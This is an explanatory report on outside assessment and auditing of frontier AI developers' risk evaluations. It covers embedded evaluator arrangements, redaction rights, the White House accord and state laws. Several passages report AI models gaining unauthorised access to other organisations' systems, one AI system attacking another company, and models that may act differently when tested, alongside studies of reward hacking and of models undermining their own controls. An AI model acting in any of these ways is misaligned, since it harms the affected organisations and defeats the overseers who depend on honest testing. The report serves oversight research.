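# Third-party assessment and government-certified auditing of frontier AI developers' catastrophic risk evaluations

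## What is being assessed, and what does it mean to certify an assessor?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a model, they test whether it could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by running a large cyberattack. In recent years they have also let outside organisations examine some of this work. This scrutiny is usually called third-party assessment, whatever the outsiders' qualifications. For the most part, no public authority decides who is fit to do it, what they must examine or what happens if they find a problem. Legislators in Washington and officials in London have considered certifying assessors, much as public authorities already certify dentists and lawyers.

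Definitions of the frontier vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier system as one whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Legislators prefer quantities that companies can look up in their own records. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill now before Congress, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and puts heavier duties on developers with large revenues and AI spending. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as the model helping with a weapon or evading control. Other laws set their own thresholds.

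### What a risk evaluation contains

Many frontier developers write down in advance how they will judge these risks, in a document called a safety framework, or a "frontier AI framework" in American legislation. Twelve companies had published one as of May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025).

A risk evaluation applies that framework to a particular model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, it typically has two stages. The first tests the model's capabilities. Staff might check, for example, whether it can answer the laboratory questions on which an amateur weapon-maker would get stuck. If the model crosses a danger threshold in the framework, the developer moves to the second stage, which is to add safeguards and test them, for instance by having people try to get round them.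 Someone must then judge in writing whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the company decides whether to release the model, keep training it or hold it back.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes it as "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure. Concluding from the scores that a model is safe enough to release also requires an argument, and an outside assessor who only reruns the tests does not assess that argument.

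### Three jobs that share the word "audit"

One job of an assessor is to produce new test results, which can reveal facts the developer may not have had. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, both government bodies, have tested models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that the institutes found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

An assessor can also check the developer's evidence and reasoning. Suppose a company reports that its model did badly at "capture the flag" exercises, which are hacking puzzles, and concludes that the model could not mount a serious cyberattack. A reviewer would ask, to use an example from the Frontier Model Forum, whether the exercises measure real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving. The reviewer can do this without access to the model.

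The remaining job is to check that the developer followed its own framework. If the framework requires a biological weapons test before every release, the assessor looks for the record of the test and compares its date with the release date, but does not judge the quality of the test as part of this job.

Buck, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood, mainly distinguishes "fact generation" from "evidence analysis", and finds it odd that well-known papers on AI auditing combine the two. They require different skills, and a specialist who tests a company's security by breaking into its computers gains little from working in the same organisation as the people who write the overall risk assessment. Buck classes compliance checks as evidence analysis. That is fair in terms of skills, but they have a much narrower scope than a review of the developer's reasoning.

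Brundage and colleagues want an audit to cover both the truth of a company's claims and the quality of its practices, because risk arises from models, hardware and management together, and testing one part can mislead about the whole. Their definition also requires deep access to non-public information. Accountants would recognise a stricter sense of audit, in which the auditor judges evidence against stated criteria and signs a conclusion, but much useful model testing involves neither step.

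"Third-party" is also used inconsistently. The glossary in *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) defines an assessor with a contract from the company as a second party, and only a reviewer with no such contract as a third party. Groves and colleagues concede that the line blurs in practice. The FRONTIER Act does not follow this distinction, and calls an auditor whom the developer hires and may pay a "third party".

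### Compliance and adequacy

A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework, while an adequacy assessment evaluates whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. A developer can pass either one and fail the other. If its framework requires almost nothing, it can pass a compliance audit every year. A developer with a demanding framework can fail the audit because somebody skipped a step that made little difference to the risk.

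Compliance audits are still useful. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees did better work when they expected an audit, and they point out that an outsider may catch lapses the company has missed. Such an audit is also comparatively easy to specify, since the developer has already written the standard that the auditor applies.

An adequacy assessment needs an external standard, and how much catastrophic risk to accept is partly a political question. The FRONTIER Act's standard is that mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. But the Center for Democracy and Technology sees little agreement about what the key risks are or how they might arise, so two honest assessors could apply this standard to the same model and reach different conclusions.

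Under the bill, large developers would undergo an annual compliance audit. The very largest would also undergo an adequacy assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the government. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill, likes this arrangement because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute, where they would soon become outdated.

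In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a writer from Fathom, the organisation that developed the IVO model, calls verification "an independent crash test of the products themselves". The comparison conveys that the verifier looks beyond the company's promises, but it makes current testing sound more standardised than it is. A crash test has a fixed speed, a fixed barrier and a dummy, whereas the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges a lack of technical standards for testing frontier capabilities. The comparison is also too narrow for the federal bill, whose adequacy assessment extends beyond the product to a developer's governance and risk monitoring.

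### Certifying the auditor

A certificate can apply to a product, a company or the person who inspects them. To certify an auditor is to vouch for the auditor's competence and independence, not for the safety of any model the auditor has examined. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considers quality marks for auditors, their methods and their firms, and leaves the certification of AI products out of its scope. The FRONTIER Act would likewise license verifiers rather than models.

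Public authorities have several ways of vouching for an auditor:

- **Registration** puts the auditor on an official list. Some registers ask for little more than a form and a fee. The UK government uses the word in a more demanding sense, in which an authority checks a person's skills and experience against professional standards. The word alone therefore says little about how good a registered auditor is.
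- **Accreditation** is for organisations. An authoritative body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, examines whether a firm can do a particular kind of assessment competently, impartially and consistently. Groves and colleagues reserve "certification" for individual professionals.
- **Licensing** is permission to do the work. Without a licence an auditor's report does not satisfy the law, and the authority can take the licence away. Under the federal bill, grounds for revocation would include a loss of independence from the AI industry.

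Accreditation and licensing can overlap. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees company auditors, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. If the law accepted audits only from accredited firms, that accreditation would in effect be a licence.

### From self-assessment to testing by the state

Regimes for checking frontier developers run from complete control by the developer to complete control by a government.

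| Regime | Who picks the assessor | Who sets the criteria | Who can act on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The developer, from its own staff | The developer | The developer's managers and board |
| Assessor chosen by contract | The developer | The developer and the assessor, by negotiation | The developer; outsiders can respond only to what it lets them see |
| Legally required audit by any competent outsider | The developer, within legal rules on competence and conflicts of interest | The law, together with the developer's own framework | The developer, and officials who receive the report, within their powers |
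| Registered auditor | The developer, from an official list | The law or a standards body | The developer and officials; the registrar can strike off a bad auditor |
| Licensed auditor | Usually the developer, from the licence holders | The government, which also approves the auditor's methods | The government, against the developer or the auditor |
| Testing by the state | The state | The state | The state, if the law lets it restrict a model |

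Self-assessment can be formal. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that reports directly to the board, as is standard in banks and listed companies. Its members still work for the company, or for a contractor the company has chosen.

An outside assessor's freedom under a contract depends on its terms. Brundage and colleagues found that when developers share non-public information, they usually do so through one-off agreements that the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessor's work.

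From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) by the law firm Skadden. An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including expertise in the safety of frontier models, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards are much less developed for frontier AI than for accounting, and the developer is the first to decide whether an auditor is competent, when it signs the contract. After the audit, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report and send both to a state agency and the attorney general, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

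Registration is still mostly at the planning stage. The UK government is assembling a consortium that could eventually set up a professional certification or registration scheme, perhaps starting with AI auditors.

A licence limits which assessors a developer can choose, but the developer still hires the verifier, at least in the federal bill. The biggest change is in the last column of the table. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. A government could also appoint the auditor itself, which is one of the options in *Public vs Private Bodies* by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024).

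State testing is at the far end of the range because the state controls the assessor, but it can be less binding on developers than a private audit. An executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 lets the federal government vet advanced models for up to a month before release, and Newsday (2026) reported that developers take part voluntarily. Illinois, by contrast, requires large developers to undergo private audits.

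Existing regimes also split the work between public bodies and private auditors. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, most of them American, and found public bodies more involved where outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive. Aviation officials help to design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only judge the auditors. For AI, Stein and colleagues would have public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests and leave much of the governance and security auditing to private firms. Their study did not measure which regimes worked, so it is weaker evidence for how governments should divide the work than for how they currently do.

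### How the question arose

President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to share safety test results with the government but, according to CGTN (2026), relied heavily on voluntary commitments. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Companies also signed the 2024 Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which give safety frameworks a central role. Homewood and colleagues report that by May 2025 two developers, Anthropic and G42, had committed to commissioning outside reviews of their compliance. In December 2025, however, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that assurance extended to compliance with the frameworks.

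Legislation began by requiring disclosure. California and New York passed laws on frontier developers in 2025, but neither requires an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a company's board or an equivalent body to oversee its risk management, but does not specify who provides the assurance. In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to mandate outside audits. Later that month, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as pending in committee.

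The White House then returned to voluntary promises, this time involving auditors. In September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

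## How do outside assessments work when the company arranges them?

Developers and their assessors usually keep the terms of their agreements private. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, is an exception. It lists the main conditions of a six-week assessment due to start in early December 2026. An "embedded" assessor works inside the developer's offices and sees material that outsiders normally do not.

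### One engagement from start to finish

The developer chooses its assessors. OpenAI picked Transluce and three other organisations for this pilot, and no public authority had to approve them. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who will work on site, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable, because thieves may target anyone with access to unreleased models. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, is another of the four assessors. It disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But a company could also use screening to keep out a known critic, and the public would struggle to tell whether it had done so.

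Transluce and its staff are taking no money from OpenAI, which will supply computing power, devices and desks. Refusing a fee removes the most familiar reason to doubt an auditor, but Transluce still depends on OpenAI for access. The two also intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, though they have not settled the details. An assessor who hopes to return has some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

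Transluce and OpenAI negotiated the scope. Transluce will examine how well some of OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. Transluce will mostly review OpenAI's evidence, but may also run some tests of its own. The pilot does not cover biological weapons or whether OpenAI follows its own safety framework.

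Within that scope, OpenAI controls access. Transluce will get a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. It will also see selected internal tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents setting out OpenAI's case that its systems are safe. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce's main leverage is that it will publicly report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

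Conversations with staff are harder to arrange, judging by the terms for Apollo Research, another assessor in the programme. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from misunderstandings and office gossip, but the rule on unapproved contacts makes it harder for an employee to raise an awkward matter in confidence.

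When Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can escalate the dispute from its OpenAI contact to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go directly to the committee, which is independent of management but still part of the organisation under assessment.

Transluce writes the report and has editorial control. OpenAI receives a copy before publication and may ask for intellectual property and other non-public information to be redacted. Transluce can tell readers if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The committee will receive the complete findings, but Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models, even if the most serious problem is found in one of them. The published terms do not oblige OpenAI to act on the findings.

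### Why assessors moved inside

Until recently most outside assessment consisted of testing a model shortly before its release. OpenAI has supported such tests since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey of AI companies' safety practices, it said that METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the British and American government institutes had worked on its o3 model as "an additional layer of validation". For GPT-5, outside teams used their own methods to test, among other things, the model's ability to deceive, hack, plan laboratory work and carry out long tasks independently.

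As the industry sees it, outsiders confirm the developer's findings and contribute expertise, while the developer remains responsible for the decision. Outsiders can also catch bad inferences, as in the Frontier Model Forum's example of the hacking puzzles. They need no authority over the company to do any of this.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes more basic limitations of testing the finished model. A model can do damage inside the company long before release, for instance by interfering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model does not examine. And a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's autonomous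 systems attacked another AI company, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo markets itself as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its point about timing holds regardless.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. The White House accord included a more general promise to work with external auditors or evaluators.

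### Anthropic: one evaluator it pays and one it does not

Anthropic first turned to the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

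*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced it is paying Accenture and said in the announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Acknowledging this does not remove the conflict of interest. Accenture is large enough that it need not depend on one client's fees, but it also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to keep a leading developer's goodwill.

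Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, as Boero (2026) noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including Accenture and SecureBio, which works on biological risks, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

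Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on financial independence. It takes no payment from Anthropic for its embedded work, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. However, it accepts free model access and tokens, the units companies use to meter model use, from several developers.

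Personal ties between assessors and developers are a weaker point. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but no outside body has ruled on whether the ties are acceptable. METR assesses Anthropic by agreement with the company. Anthropic has compared the METR team to examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners answer to a government with legal powers over the bank.

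### OpenAI: four assessors with separate subjects

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* assigns a different subject to each of the four organisations. Transluce has the alignment tests. Apollo Research will send six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

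METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. The two have also preliminarily agreed on a separate assessment of the monitors.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's research may well make models safer, but the public should not expect the same kind of independent judgement from Goodfire as from Apollo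 or METR.

OpenAI has rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods, but the programme falls short of what Altman promised. NPR quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages could show how staff discuss a problem before anyone writes it up for an assessor. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

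### Google, Meta and SpaceX

For Google and Meta, the best-documented arrangement is a METR pilot that also included Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers whole companies instead of single models, and METR designed the exercise to be repeatable at regular intervals. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. To assess whether AI agents might intentionally cause harm within the companies, METR examined the agents' capabilities, possible motives and opportunities.

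METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public report, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a collection of METR's posts. Studying four companies together let METR compare their practices, which embedding in one of them would not allow, but it also required four separate permissions.

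METR also lists Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments. SpaceX's AI arm, which develops the Grok models, is not on the list. Where no law requires an assessment, a developer that dislikes scrutiny can choose not to arrange one.

### Who decides what the public reads

METR carried out its two main reviews of Anthropic in autumn 2026 under different terms. For the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes used only the company's internal risk report. They worked under an agreement that predated METR's employee-like access, and they describe the review as "relatively lightweight". For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, METR staff worked inside the company.

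| Assessment | Company's power before publication | What the assessor may tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's four-company pilot, early 2026 | Each company approves the release of its non-public information | METR's own conclusions, without company editing |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October | Veto over the whole review and redaction of any part | That Anthropic used neither power |
| METR at Anthropic, November | Redaction of any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether important findings depended on it |
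| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | Requests for redaction; no results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Requests for redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions, and any refusal to confirm what employees said |

An assessor's right to describe its own constraints, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency", matters a good deal. If a report is edited to remove important evidence and does not say so, readers will not know to discount its conclusion. However, disclosing that evidence is missing does not let anyone else check that evidence.

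Redaction can also help the assessor, since a company may show an outsider material it would never publish. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version of Anthropic's report with five passages missing from the public one, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In a 2025 review, METR also interviewed key employees. In both reviews, METR tested the company's reasoning against more evidence than the public had, without having to place staff inside the company.

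### What the access has produced

Preparing for METR's assessment evidently led Anthropic to notice a gap in its own search for incidents before METR had assessed anything. In July 2026, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. It might have found the gap without preparing for METR, but it had already published its first account when staff discovered the missing transcripts.

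#### The October review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions, citing their limited ability to do harm covertly, their dispositions, and the monitoring and other safeguards that would limit the damage. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was also that the risk was low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

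So METR endorsed the conclusion but rejected much of the support for it. This matters because an argument that relies on models' limited abilities gets weaker as models improve. Eventually the case will have to rest on the safeguards, which METR found less convincing. After seeing material that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

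Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it removed nothing. METR made minor edits after hearing from the company but changed none of its conclusions. An uncertified assessor thus published an unwelcome judgement about the company that had given it access. This is a single case, however. If a company did veto a review, outsiders might never learn that it existed, so the published reviews cannot show how often a veto matters.

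#### The November assessment

METR next examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If each generation of AI systems helps to build a better one, dangerous capabilities could arrive before safeguards are ready. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

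METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published part of the argument relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimated that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4, which might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and stressed how uncertain this was.

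In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Access to the private risk report also mattered. Anthropic's public report described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was defensible,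 but it sounded more certain than the private one, and only someone who had seen both could point this out.

Anthropic let METR's report include its main conclusions about risk but redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could accelerate other developers. This is a reasonable safety concern, since instructions for faster AI research would be dangerous in careless hands. But a company would also want to withhold this information for purely commercial reasons, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

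The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to put it together. A second team might have reached a different answer from the same data, but none can try without Anthropic's permission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report, but wants Congress to see the full version, by subpoena if necessary.

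#### What a certificate would have changed

Certifying METR would not have restored the missing evidence, because Anthropic's right to redact came from its agreement with METR and did not depend on METR's qualifications. Similarly, a certified auditor working under the October terms would still have faced a possible veto.

Certification would have helped readers judge METR's skill and independence, which they have to rely on when they cannot inspect the evidence themselves. Without it, they have only METR's reputation, its published work and its own disclosures. These provide some evidence of independence, since METR has publicly criticised Anthropic more than once while depending on it for access. But a newcomer with no such record could sign a similar contract, and the public would have little basis for judging whether it was rigorous or simply deferred to the company.

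METR has been wary of calling itself an auditor. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies seldom make structured claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. On this view, the most useful thing an assessor can do for now is make the evidence public so that other researchers can debate what it means. The evidence was the part of METR's November work that Anthropic's redactions cut most.

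## What do the White House accord and the laws already passed require?

Assessors such as METR and Transluce work on whatever terms they can negotiate with a developer, but governments have begun to set some terms. In September 2026, six companies promised the White House that they would use outside auditors or evaluators. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that address outside assessment, but only Illinois requires an annual independent audit, and none of the four requires developers to use a certified auditor.

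### A one-page promise to the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here refers broadly to AI. Trump signed an executive order the same day replacing the older term with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

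Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The White House now lists Musk's company as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, have not signed. The document is two pages long, and Mascellino reports that one of them contains the signatures.

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four commitments. Each company is to:

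- run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking into other systems;
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work;
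- appoint an independent committee of the board of directors to oversee the arrangements and receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

The outside auditor's task is fairly narrow. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The company decides what they are intended to do. Suppose it builds a monitor that it expects to catch 60% of a model's attempts to reach the open internet, and the monitor does catch 60%. The auditor can report that the monitor operates as intended without assessing whether 60% is enough.

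Accountants similarly distinguish between how well a control is designed and how well it operates. Under the accord, outsiders mainly assess operation, so their review is closer to a compliance audit than to an adequacy assessment. The review still demands more than checking paperwork, because an auditor can hardly tell whether a monitor works without testing it or examining someone else's tests. A determined auditor could also argue that a 60% catch rate falls short of the "robust" controls the accord calls for, but the accord doesn't define "robust", so the company could disagree.

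The phrase "auditor or evaluator" is broad. METR has been careful not to call itself an auditor, but it is plainly an evaluator, so Anthropic's existing arrangement with METR probably satisfies the accord. OpenAI could say the same of its four embedded assessors, although each covers only part of what the company does. The promise may therefore have the least effect on Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had the most outside scrutiny, and the most on a company such as SpaceX, which METR did not list among the companies that had piloted its risk assessments.

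### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, which Stan reports is chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance with the accord, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

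The order of these steps is a little awkward, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably apply. An auditor hired early could give useful advice on the standards, but would then be judging controls based on its own advice. The board committee might also meet before the auditor has any findings, in which case its first review would rest on the company's own account.

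The December statement also describes the outsider's job differently. In September the outsider was to assess whether controls worked, but in December the companies agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which sounds more like a continuing job, and the White House no longer mentioned evaluators. Officials may just have been summarising. If they did mean to change the job, neither document explains how.

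Several things are missing from both documents:

- There are no qualifications for the auditor beyond independence, and no test of independence. A firm that the developer pays, or that sells the developer's products to other businesses, is not obviously excluded.
- Nobody has set a date by which an auditor must finish, as Stan notes. A company could meet the December deadline with a signed contract.
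- There is no penalty. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the government announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing.
- The commitments do not specify what the auditor may see, and they include no duty to publish the findings. Reports go to the board committee.

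A company that ignored the accord might still face some legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers, and it could treat a broken public promise about safety as deception. But this is a weak safeguard, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a vague promise, and the commission would have to be willing to bring the case. Duball notes that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with AI used for harmful purposes.

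The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Trump still opposes federal legislation, so for now any binding duties on American developers come from the states.

### California: disclosure of outside assessment

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

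A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. It must describe in the framework, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

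Neither provision requires anyone to hire an evaluator. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that outsiders played no part in its assessment of a model. The law sets no qualifications for third parties and gives them no right of access. It relies on publicity, since customers, journalists and rival companies can see which developers involved outsiders and may draw conclusions about those that did not.

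California's requirement that developers follow their published frameworks can turn a voluntary promise into a legal one. If a developer's framework says an outside group will test every major model for biological risks, and the developer releases a model without that test, it has broken the law. The state attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This could also give the White House accord some force in California, because a signatory that wrote its promise of an outside auditor into its framework would have to keep it. But a cautious company has a reason to promise less, since California doesn't penalise developers for declining to make a commitment.

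California lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the complete version for five years. This resembles the right METR negotiated to tell readers when Anthropic had removed something, but in California the developer itself must explain the redaction, and no outsider has to confirm that the explanation is fair.

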